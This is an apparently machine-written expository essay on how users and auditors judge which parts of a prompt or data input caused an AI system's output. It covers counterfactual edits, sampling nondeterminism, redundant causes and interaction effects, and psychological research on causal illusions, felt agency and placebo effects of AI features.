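# Whether Users and Auditors Can Identify Which Inputs Drove an AI System's Output

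## What it means for an input to drive an output

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A scoring system takes in data fields, such as the income and debts on a loan application, and produces a number or a decision. People who use these systems or are affected by them form beliefs about which part of the input led to the output. A user may blame a refusal on one word in the prompt, and a rejected loan applicant may suspect her postcode. Auditors, who are people or automated agents that examine what a system does and why, form the same sort of beliefs, usually with better tools. Many of these beliefs can be tested by changing the suspected part of the input, running the system again and comparing the outputs. Whether people's beliefs match the test results is a question for psychology as much as for computer science, and answering it requires a definition of what the tests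 measure.

### What the system receives

An input is anything the system receives before it produces the output in question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sorts the contents of a conversation by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The model also receives tool messages, which carry the results of other programs such as a web search, and its own earlier replies. Retrieved documents reach the model in one of these types of message. A scoring system's inputs are its data fields, some of which the operator may have bought or computed without the applicant's knowledge.

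Few users see all of the input a model receives. According to OpenAI, users may not know about system and developer messages, and developers may not know about the system messages that OpenAI inserts. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which parts remain. A person guessing which input drove an answer may therefore not know about the one that did.

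A language model's output also depends partly on chance. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the answer often still varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes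 requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a similar sensitivity to batch size and to the number and version of the processors. If someone edits a prompt once and gets a different answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the difference, because the answer might have changed anyway.

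### The effect of an edit

A driver is an input, or a part of one, whose change would alter the output or alter how often a behaviour occurs. The definition rests on intervention. It concerns what happens when someone changes the input, and a phrase does not become a driver by being prominent, or by resembling something in the answer. The controlled change is a counterfactual edit, and for a system with random outputs its effect is a difference between two rates:

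*effect of the edit = rate of the behaviour on the original input − rate of the behaviour on the edited input*

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this calculation. A user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down, and adds the second argument. Called with 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. When the same prompt was run 30 times at temperature 1.0, 26 responses misstated the range. An automated investigator then renamed the parameters to a and b, leaving the arithmetic and every function call unchanged, and ran the new version 30 times. The mistake appeared once. The rate fell from 87 percent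 to 3 percent, an effect of about 83 percentage points, so the parameter names were a driver of the mistake.

The 83 points are based on a second model's answers to one fixed yes-or-no question about each response: did it give the range as topping out at or near "max"? A response that never mentioned the range counted as a "no". So the experiment shows that the misstatement nearly vanished, which is a slightly weaker result than showing that Gemma began to get the range right.

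Thirty runs are enough to detect an effect of this size, but not a small one. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, a rate from 30 runs has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13. Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this by counting an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by at most 15. A phrase that raises a refusal rate from 2 percent to 5 percent is also a driver under the definition and might matter a great deal across millions of conversations, but detecting it reliably would take several hundred runs of each version.

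There is a simpler test for a single output. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the step-by-step text that some models write before their answer. They say that one sentence depends on an earlier one if deleting only the earlier sentence makes the model replace the later one with a sentence that has a different meaning. They ran the models at temperature 0 and compared single outputs. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10, and only a rating of 2 or lower counted as a change, which helps avoid counting trivial rewordings.

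Training data are also causes of an output, but of a different kind, because they shaped the model before any prompt arrived and changing them would require retraining it.

### Where removing one thing at a time fails

Removing each part of the input in turn and seeing what changes can show which parts drove the output. This method fails when either of two parts would have been enough on its own to produce the output.

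Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a system prompt that forbids advice on doses, and a user who asks about a dose mentions that she is twelve. Suppose also that either fact alone would make the chatbot refuse.

| System prompt forbids dose advice | User says she is twelve | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refusal |
| no | yes | refusal |
| yes | no | refusal |
| no | no | answer |

If an auditor starts from the top row and deletes only the rule, the system still refuses. It also refuses if the auditor deletes only the age. Deleting both lowers the refusal rate from 100 percent to zero. A careless auditor who tested only the single deletions would measure no effect and wrongly conclude that neither fact contributed to the refusal.

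Philosophers and lawyers have long known this structure. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a paper on mathematical definitions of causation, illustrates it with a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The "but-for" test, which courts use widely in injury cases, asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. By that test, neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire. The definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl fixes this by allowing the test to be run under altered circumstances. Without the match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and by the same argument so does the match. Halpern's later revision, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), treats each as only part of a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes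 with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) likewise finds that the two together pass its test but neither does alone. These definitions disagree about what to call a cause, but they agree on every row of the table, which is what matters to an auditor.

If the refusal had needed both facts, deleting either one would have prevented it. Each fact would then have had an effect of 100 points, and the two effects would have summed to 200. The effects of removing inputs one at a time are therefore not shares of a whole, and a statement such as "the system prompt accounts for 60 percent of this answer" has no meaning until someone specifies a rule for dividing the credit. One rule, which Halpern reviews, gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the pharmacy example, each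 fact scores 1/2 when either is sufficient and 1 when both are necessary. A voter in an 11–0 election scores 1/6, because five other votes must switch before hers decides the result.

This redundancy is common in language models because much of what a prompt contains is already stored in the model. A model given an encyclopaedia page on France and asked for the capital will very likely still answer Paris if the page is deleted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes the general point that knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can mask the effect of a passage in the prompt. *MaxShapley* (2025) observes that retrieved documents also overlap with one another in search engines that write their answers from several sources. Some scoring methods handle this overlap better by removing parts in many combinations.

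Removing inputs, in any combination, still does not show whether the model in the France example copied the answer from the page or ignored the page and relied on its weights. Halpern describes a parallel case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. A model of the event that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish Suzy's part from Billy's. It also needs variables for whose rock hit. In a language model, the corresponding variables are inside the network, and editing the prompt does not change them directly.

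### Interactions

Redundancy is one kind of interaction between parts of an input. Two parts interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding such interactions, uses the example of a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding the word "never" switches a sentiment model's rating from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination rather than from either word alone.

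Long inputs have too many combinations of present and absent parts to check them all. Six words allow 64 combinations, while twenty parts allow over a million. Kang and colleagues handle inputs of around a thousand parts by relying on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. How much separate scores miss will vary with the task. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs fewer runs of the model, the parts chosen by accounting for interactions had over 20 percent more influence on the output than those chosen by separate scores. That gain is worthwhile, but it also suggests that separate scores find a good deal.

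### What to change, and what to put in its place

Whoever edits an input has to decide how large a piece to edit. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a model's response to parts of its prompt, works mainly with sentences but leaves the choice to the application. Kang and colleagues use single words for film reviews and whole sentences for questions about encyclopaedia articles. The choice can change the finding. If three sentences in a report state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so an auditor working sentence by sentence will find no driver. Deleting the whole report shows that it drove the output, but not which of its contents mattered.

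Testing a piece of the input also involves a choice between deleting it and replacing it, and deletion can change the task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that asked how long a 360-piece puzzle would take at given rates of work, required a unit conversion, and told the model to report a smaller value than it had calculated. Removing the conversion requirement changed the answer in all five runs, while removing the instruction to understate changed it in none. Removing the puzzle's size and the rates of work changed the answer in only one of five runs, even though the problem can't be solved without them. With nothing left to calculate, the model guessed one or two hours, and its original answer had been one hour. Replacing 360 pieces with 3,600 would have kept the task intact and tested whether the answer depends on the number.

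Replacing an input, however, measures its effect only relative to the replacement. In the randomNum case, Karvonen and colleagues found that "upper" and "lower" trigger the mistake just as "max" and "min" do, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppress it. If the investigator had tried only "upper" and "lower", the rate would have stayed high and the names would have looked irrelevant. If an edit changes several things at once, no one can tell which of them had the effect. Some behaviours also change under almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Each of these changes passes the formal test for a driver, but it would be a stretch to say that any of them explains the name.

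### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks why Gemma got the range wrong may want to know several different things, and the answers can come apart.

An explanation can convince people without matching what the system did. "Gemma is bad at arithmetic" sounds right to many people but fits poorly with the experiment, because the arithmetic was the same in both versions of the script. Researchers distinguish between plausibility and faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the usual definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg: plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by the same two researchers, argues that researchers should test faithfulness separately from plausibility and treat it as a matter of degree,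 since almost any method fails a strict yes-or-no standard on some counterexample.

Faithfulness concerns whether the system used the input. Researchers cannot observe this directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the proxies they use rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Counterfactual edits, one such proxy, give strong evidence that an output depended on an input, but they do not describe the computation in between. Support differs from use, because a document can confirm every word of an answer that the model produced without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the document would confirm the same words equally well if another model had written them.

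An explanation may also help a reader predict the system's output on changed inputs, and the extent to which it does so is called its counterfactual simulatability. "Gemma was misled by the parameter names" is useful in this way because it leads the reader to expect a different result if the parameters are renamed. A complete printout of the model's weights would be as faithful as possible but wouldn't help anyone predict the output. Readers can often predict a fair amount without an explanation, so an explanation should be judged by how much it improves their predictions.

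Experiments that show which inputs drove an output do not settle who is responsible for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists assigning blame among the purposes of human explanation, alongside learning, checking, teaching and persuasion. Halpern separates blame from causation with the case of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect. The doctor may be blameless if he had no way of knowing about the side effect. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds live bullets and no one knows which, one marksman causes the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the parameter names drove Gemma's mistake, but the fault might still lie with the programmer who chose misleading names, with Google for releasing a model that relies on them, or with a user who did not check the answer.

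## How people infer causes from prompts, settings and results

Most users form firm views about what works within a few weeks by changing their prompts and reading the answers. Few test a phrase by running the same prompt many times with and without it. One user always tells the model to think carefully, and another keeps a setting on because the answers seemed to improve on the day she found it. Psychologists studied beliefs of this kind long before chatbots existed, using moving shapes, fictitious medicines and lights that come on after someone presses a button. They found that people rely on a few cues that usually work. Experimenters can fairly reliably make those cues fail, and the conditions they use to do so resemble ordinary prompting.

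### Timing

The simplest cue is timing. In experiments published in 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed observers a small square that moved until it touched a second square. The first square then stopped and the second moved off. After a single showing, observers reported seeing the first square push the second, even if they knew that the display was only lines painted on a rotating disc behind a slit. When Michotte inserted a pause of about a fifth of a second between the contact and the second movement, most observers saw two separate movements instead.

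A chatbot usually takes longer than that to answer, so its users infer the connection more than they see it. Closeness in time still affects what they infer. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, a review of two decades of experiments, call it the main cue that humans and other animals use to infer causes, and add that the inference is often correct. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that causes come before their effects, so people can use the order of events as evidence of which caused which.

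The order of events does little to show which input drove a language model's answer, because the system prompt, the retrieved documents and every sentence of the user's message all come before it. The user's latest edit stands out because she has just made it, but its recency has no bearing on how much it contributed.

### Comparing cases with and without the phrase

Repeated cases carry more information than timing. Psychologists sort them by whether the possible cause was present and whether the result occurred, and measure the relation between the two by the contingency, written ΔP:

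*ΔP = P(result | cause present) − P(result | cause absent)*

The first term is the proportion of cases with the cause in which the result occurred, and the second is the same proportion for cases without the cause. ΔP is positive if the result is more common with the cause than without it, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common.

In an invented example, a user likes to end her prompts with "take your time". She gets 16 good answers from 20 prompts with the phrase and 4 good answers from 5 prompts without it.

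| | Good answers | Poor answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Phrase left out | 4 | 1 | 80% |

ΔP is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so her record contains no evidence that the phrase helps. But she is likely to remember the sixteen times she used the phrase and got what she wanted.

She does the same subtraction that measures the effect of a counterfactual edit, but her evidence is weaker than an auditor's. An auditor runs two versions of one prompt, whereas she compares different prompts, and those with the phrase may also differ in other ways that affect the result. If she adds the phrase mainly to her hardest questions, equal success rates with and without it could mean that it helps a good deal. Lange and Kording give a similar example from education. Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades because able students need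 less time, so it would be wrong to conclude that struggling students should work less.

Her sample is also small. The difference between 16 out of 20 and 4 out of 5 has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so a phrase that truly raised or lowered her success rate by 15 points could easily have produced these results. She has no grounds for thinking the phrase works, but she has not shown that it is useless. Using the phrase in about half of the 25 prompts would reduce the standard error only to about 16 points.

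ΔP has another limitation, which is that it depends on how much room there was for improvement. If 80 percent of answers are good anyway, no phrase can add more than 20 points. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure in 1997 that corrects for this, called causal power. For a cause that promotes the result, it is:

*causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(result | cause absent))*

The formula assumes that the phrase acts independently of everything else that can produce a good answer. Let b be the rate of good answers without the phrase, and q the probability that the phrase would produce a good answer by itself. When the phrase is present, an answer is poor only if both the phrase and the other causes fail to produce a good one, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − b). The rate of good answers with the phrase is therefore b + q(1 − b), and solving for q gives Cheng's formula.

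In the invented record, causal power is 0/0.2, which is zero. If 18 out of 20 answers had been good with the phrase, ΔP would have been only 0.1, but causal power would have been 0.5, meaning that the phrase improved half of the answers that would otherwise have been poor. If every answer is good without the phrase, the denominator is zero and causal power is undefined. This is appropriate because more successes could not show whether the phrase does anything. A user who asks a capable model easy questions is close to this situation.

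### Frequent causes and frequent results

An illusion of causality is the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence shows no causal link. Matute and colleagues describe the standard way of producing it. Participants imagine they are doctors and read the records of fictitious patients, usually 40 or 50, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. The experimenters make the recovery rate the same with and without the drug, so ΔP is zero. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating is 0, but people commonly give a much higher one.

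People rate an ineffective drug more highly when 75 percent of patients recover, with or without it, than when 25 percent do. Ratings also rise when the proportion of patients who take the drug goes from 25 to 75 percent. One experiment in the review varied both frequencies. Half the participants saw the possible cause on 80 percent of trials and half on 20 percent. Within each half, the result occurred on 80 percent of trials for some participants and 20 percent for others. The illusion that the cause produced the result was strongest when both were frequent.

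Matute and colleagues explain this by the extra weight people give to coincidences, the trials on which both the cause and the result occur. If each occurs independently on 80 percent of trials, they coincide on 64 trials in every hundred. If each occurs on 20 percent, they coincide on 4. The user in the invented example matches the 80/80 condition, because 20 of her 25 prompts contained the phrase and 20 of her 25 answers were good.

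The effect of frequent results also appears without the medical story. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early experiment in which people chose on each of 40 trials whether to press a button, then judged how strongly pressing it caused a light to come on. They judged the link stronger when the light came on often, even when pressing made no difference. More recently, *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports two experiments in which people rated their control over a light bulb higher when it lit more often.

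People who want a result tend to try for it at every opportunity, so they rarely see whether it would have happened anyway. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) tested what happens when something discourages them from trying. Its 74 participants decided whether to give a drug called Batatrim to each of 50 fictitious patients, 35 of whom recovered whatever the participant did. One group learned that the drug gave every patient a severe and permanent rash, and the other heard nothing about side effects. The group that heard nothing used the drug about 34 percentage points more often and rated its effectiveness about 22 points higher. In a statistical analysis, the difference in use accounted for the whole difference in ratings.

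That analysis alone leaves some doubt about whether using the drug led participants to believe in it, since those who came to believe in it might also have used it more. Matute and colleagues describe a better test, in which some participants received a small supply of the drug, which forced them to use it rarely, and others received a large supply. Those with the large supply formed the stronger illusion. In the same series, other people made no decisions, and each watched the exact sequence of decisions and recoveries that one of the active participants had produced. The watchers' illusions were about as strong as those of the active participants. This suggests that someone who reads a long run of posts about a successful prompt could come to believe in it without ever having typed it.

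Advice can also lead to an illusion of causality. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, one group of participants was told beforehand that eight of ten patients who took the drug had recovered, and another that eight of ten who had not taken it had recovered. As the title indicates, this information produced the illusion by changing how often people used the drug, and so which cases they saw. A prompt tip that reports only successes resembles what the first group was told.

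### How large the illusion is, and what reduces it

The usual rating scale exaggerates the illusion of causation. It runs from no effect to complete effectiveness, so a participant who is unsure can only err upwards. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023) reports an experiment in which 119 people saw a machine with a light that was on for 24 of 32 trials. An electric shock followed on 75 percent of trials whether the light was on or off. People who used the usual scale rated the light's effect at 56.79 out of 100 on average. The average was 39.29 among those whose scale ran from "definitely prevents shock" through zero to "definitely causes shock". The illusion also appeared on the two-way scale, so it is real, but earlier experiments that used the one-way scale probably overstated its size.

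Ng and colleagues also asked participants how many shocks to expect in 100 trials with the light on and in 100 with it off. The correct answer to both was 75. On average, participants said 71.5 for the light on, which was close, but only 44.8 for the light off, so they badly underestimated how often shocks occurred without the supposed cause. Similarly, a user who puts a favourite phrase in most of her prompts may know roughly how often she succeeds with it but misjudge how well she would do without it. Bad estimates don't fully explain the illusion, because in a second experiment, where the light and the shock each occurred on half the trials, people estimated both rates accurately and still gave positive causal ratings.

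Judging whether a phrase improves an answer differs from judging whether a patient recovered, because answers vary in quality and a user sees them over weeks. *Causal illusions in the classroom* lists studies closer to these conditions, which found the effect of frequent results when the result varied by degrees and when participants saw only one trial a day for 24 days. A more important difference is that a user can often tell from the answer itself whether an instruction had an effect. If she writes "answer in French" and the model answers in French, she is almost certainly right to credit the instruction. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* points out that people are generally good at detecting relations that do exist. The illusion is a greater risk with phrases meant to improve answers in some general way, because most answers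 are good anyway and a good answer doesn't show whether the phrase helped.

The best-supported remedy is to leave the cause out more often. Matute and colleagues report that people accurately judge that their actions have no effect when experimenters tell them to find out whether they have any control, rather than to get as many good results as possible, and advise them to act on about half the trials. Teaching can have a similar effect. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an earlier programme in which high-school pupils who learned how to test a causal claim gave the drug to fewer patients and formed weaker illusions. Explaining the quality of the evidence seems to help less. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, researchers told people that patients had been randomly assigned to take the drug, so sicker patients were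 no more likely to receive it, but the illusion did not diminish.

### The feeling of having caused it

A user who gets a good answer may also feel that she brought it about. Psychologists call this feeling of having caused an action and its result the sense of agency. It can arise from a single event. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people infer that they caused an act when the thought of the act comes before it, the thought is consistent with the act, and no other cause accompanies it. Nahmias (2005) traces the idea to David Hume's account of how people perceive causes in general. Wegner later wrote in a summary of the theory that the experience of will indicates that people think they caused an action but does not reveal how the action came about.

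Wegner and Wheatley tested the first condition in their "I Spy" experiment. A participant and an accomplice moved a cursor together over a picture of small objects, using a board fixed to a computer mouse. About every thirty seconds they stopped the cursor, and the participant rated how much she had intended the stop. Both wore headphones. The participant sometimes heard the name of an object in the picture, and on some trials the accomplice had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on that object. Participants rated these forced stops as more intentional when they heard the word five seconds or one second before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

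Critics have questioned what the participants were reporting. Because their fingers were on the board as it moved, they may have felt, correctly, that they had taken part in a joint movement, without feeling that a thought of theirs had caused the stop. Nahmias (2002) objects more broadly that accepting Wegner's theory would threaten people's conception of themselves as free and responsible, and that Wegner cannot also preserve the place of conscious will in moral life. Researchers studying prompting don't have to settle that dispute, because they need only the narrower claim that people are more inclined to credit themselves with an event when a matching thought comes shortly before it.

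Other experiments, which did not use a shared mouse, also support the narrower claim. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had people put a voodoo hex on another person. Participants were more likely to believe they had harmed the victim if the researchers had first led them to think ill of that person. In a second study, spectators watched a fellow student shoot baskets and were more likely to think they had influenced his success if they had first thought positively about it. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe work by Sato and Yasuda in which people felt they had caused an event that something else had produced, because it matched their prediction.

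Prompting easily meets all three of Wegner's conditions. The user decides what she wants, types it, and receives something that fits. But it meets the third condition, that no other cause is apparent, only because she cannot see the other causes. The answer may be good because of chance in how the model sampled tokens, or because of a system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a paper on users' views of system prompts, reproduces a 2025 change to the published instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company deleted a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A user who happened to rephrase a question at about that time and got a milder answer could reasonably have credited her own rewording.

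The sense of agency is also too coarse to identify which input drove the output. A user can correctly believe that she caused the answer, since there would have been none without her prompt, and still be wrong about which part of the prompt mattered.

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described a related belief, that one can control matters of chance, and called it the illusion of control. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, which some chose and others were given. When later asked their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Choosing a ticket could not affect the draw, but Langer argued that features normally associated with skill, such as choice, lead people to treat luck as if they could influence it. Wording a prompt does take some skill, which makes it hard to recognise how much of the result is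 luck.

### Felt control over computers

Research on computers has measured the sense of agency in two ways, and Limerick and colleagues warn that they capture different things. The judgement of agency is what people say when asked whether they were in control. The feeling of agency is a lower-level experience that people may not put into words, and researchers measure it indirectly through an effect called intentional binding. When people press a button and cause a beep, they typically perceive the press and the beep as closer together in time than they were, while an involuntary movement makes the interval seem longer. The measure works best at intervals of less than a second, so it suits buttons and touchscreens better than chatbots, whose answers take seconds or minutes.

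Automation can make people feel more or less in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews a flight-simulator study in which people felt less responsible for avoiding a collision as the autopilot did more of the work. It also describes a game in which players steered a dot that responded after a delay. Players felt more in control when the computer silently ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. They got the result they wanted more often and credited themselves. A language model that works out what a user meant from a clumsy prompt may have the same effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

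People can also underestimate their control. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people feel less agency when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same. Their sense of control follows cues such as success, effort and the machine's apparent independence, which may not match their actual influence. Deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong is a separate judgement with its own causes.

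### Settings that do nothing and help that is not there

If people infer control from success, they should also feel in control when they use a setting that does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in 2018 with social media feeds. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) summarises their finding that settings which supposedly regulated the feed's content raised people's satisfaction and their feelings of control and trust, even when the settings had no effect. A feed changes all the time, so a user who moves a slider will soon see something that fits her choice.

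Kosch and colleagues compare such effects to the medical placebo, a sham treatment that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. They tested whether describing an AI system to people could have a similar effect. In their first experiment, 369 people solved word puzzles online. The researchers told one group that an AI would read their faces through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them do their best. They told a second group that the system would adjust to their errors, and a third that they would get no help. In fact, no one got help, and all three groups solved puzzles of the same difficulty. The two groups that were promised help expected to do better and, after finishing, still thought they had. However, their error rates did not differ significantly from the third group's.

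In the second experiment, 100 people worked on word puzzles twice, once believing that the webcam system was helping them and once believing that they had no help. They rated their own performance higher when they believed the AI was helping, but their errors again did not differ significantly. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, though this may only be because people who are good at word puzzles know it. The experiment does not rule out an effect of belief on performance, but it shows that people can report an improvement that does not appear in their results.

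Descriptions have also changed how people judge other products. According to Kosch and colleagues, players found a game more immersive after hearing that it adapted to them, although it did not. In another study, people preferred a robot described as having many features to one described as having few, although the interface was identical.

These findings mean that comparing a new feature with no feature cannot show whether the feature works if people know which one they have. The comparison needs a third version that has the same description as the feature but does nothing. Such placebo controls are routine in drug trials but rare in interface research. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing papers and found four studies that compared a working system with a sham one. A user who judges a new "expert" mode for herself faces the same problem, because she knows the mode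 is on and may read its answers more generously as a result.

### What users believe about their own prompts

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while using Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a web browser. Almost every participant had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies contradicted one another. Some gave as much detail as they could because they believed a more detailed prompt brought a more detailed answer. Others were brief or split the task into several short prompts because they believed the system missed details in long ones. Others wrote as they would to a person. Most had found their strategy by trial and error, and some had tips from friends or social media. None mentioned guidance from the companies that make the systems.

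Two other beliefs in that study make errors about causes more likely. Many participants mistakenly thought that asking the same question again later would get the same answer if the underlying sources had not changed. They also thought that different wording would change the answer. Anyone who holds both beliefs will attribute every change in the answer to the change in wording and see no reason to run the same prompt twice. Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot failed, assuming that a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked. Users who assume this will treat a failure as evidence about their own skill, so it will not lead them to doubt the effect of wording.

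Trial and error can also mislead users because they stop when they succeed. Suppose a model answers a certain question well half the time, whatever the wording, and a user rewrites her prompt until she gets a good answer. Her final wording succeeded on its only attempt and all the earlier ones failed, which gives a ΔP of 1. The final wording therefore looks decisive, although it would fail half the time if she kept running it.

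People also bring habits from older tools. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that frequent ChatGPT users tended towards direct and detached phrasing, people with more search engine experience kept writing separate, self-contained queries, and voice assistant users phrased their prompts as commands. The interface can encourage these habits. Seymour and colleagues found that most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was close to the truth, and Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. Because of this comparison, some participants suspected paid placement when a result surprised them, as they would with a search page.

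Users' prompting habits seem to change with experience. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts contained fewer markers of politeness and left the requested action unstated more often, by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the system to work out what they want. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked the prompt writers what they believed, and the people sharing conversations in 2025 may have been different from those sharing them in 2023.

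Direct tests of these beliefs are lacking. Interviews record what users think without checking it, and the experiments on contingency test people's beliefs about drugs and lights. Researchers could ask regular users which of their habitual phrases help, run those users' prompts with and without the phrases, and compare the measured effects with the predictions. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the claim that users overrate their favourite phrases is an inference from other tasks. The inference is strong for a phrase used in nearly every prompt with mostly good results, but much weaker for an instruction whose effect is visible in the answer.

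An odd belief about wording may still be true. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on using models to classify text, cites findings by Battle and Gollapudi that seemingly worthless changes to a prompt can affect performance, and that the best prompt may not make sense to a human reader. Karvonen and colleagues found, for example, that parameter names misled Gemma. Few users would have guessed this, and anyone who did would have sounded superstitious.

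Finding the best wording by experience can also require far more cases than anyone collects. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies small models that predict sequences of two symbols, an artificial setting simple enough for the researchers to calculate which prompt is best. When they tried to identify that prompt by running each candidate 100,000 times and comparing average scores, they picked the right one about 80 percent of the time.

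## Whom people name as the cause: user, developer or AI

When an AI system does something unexpected, people rarely name everything that caused it. Suppose an office assistant program deletes the wrong folder. The deletion required a user's request, a setting that let the program delete files, a model trained by a company, and a working computer. Most people would mention only one or two of these. Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for picking out one of several contributing factors as "the" cause. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates it with a forest fire that follows a lightning strike. People say the lightning caused the fire and don't mention the oxygen in the air, although they know the fire needed both.

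Removing either the lightning or the oxygen would have prevented the fire, so a counterfactual edit would not distinguish between them. People must therefore have some reason other than the fire's dependence on the lightning for naming it, rather than the oxygen, as the cause.

### Rare and common factors

People tend to name the least expected factor as the cause if an outcome needed several factors together, but the most expected one if any single factor would have been enough. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* reports two experiments that varied the probability of each event and found both patterns.

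One theory, the counterfactual effect-size model, explains both with a single calculation. It proposes that people imagine many alternative versions of what happened, in which likely events occur often and unlikely ones seldom. They then judge a factor by how closely its presence correlates with the outcome across those versions. In the full model, the imagined versions also stay fairly close to the actual event, but the arithmetic is simpler without that. Suppose the outcome needs two independent factors. Let p be the probability of the factor under judgement and r the probability of the other. Then:

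*correlation = √( r(1 − p) / (1 − pr) )*

In the office example, suppose the deletion setting is on in 90 percent of sessions and users ask the program to "clean up" in 10 percent. If a deletion needs both, it correlates with the request at 0.94 and with the setting at only 0.10. The model therefore predicts that people will name the user's request as the cause, although turning off the setting would also have prevented the deletion. If either were enough by itself, the two correlations would swap.

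This preference can be useful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives the same pattern from a model in which a speaker chooses which cause to name to a listener who may want to change the outcome. The request and the setting both drove the deletion, but which one is worth mentioning depends on who will act on the answer. A user who hears that her request caused the deletion learns what to avoid, since the setting is nearly always on. An administrator of ten thousand sessions would benefit more from hearing about the setting, because he can switch it off.

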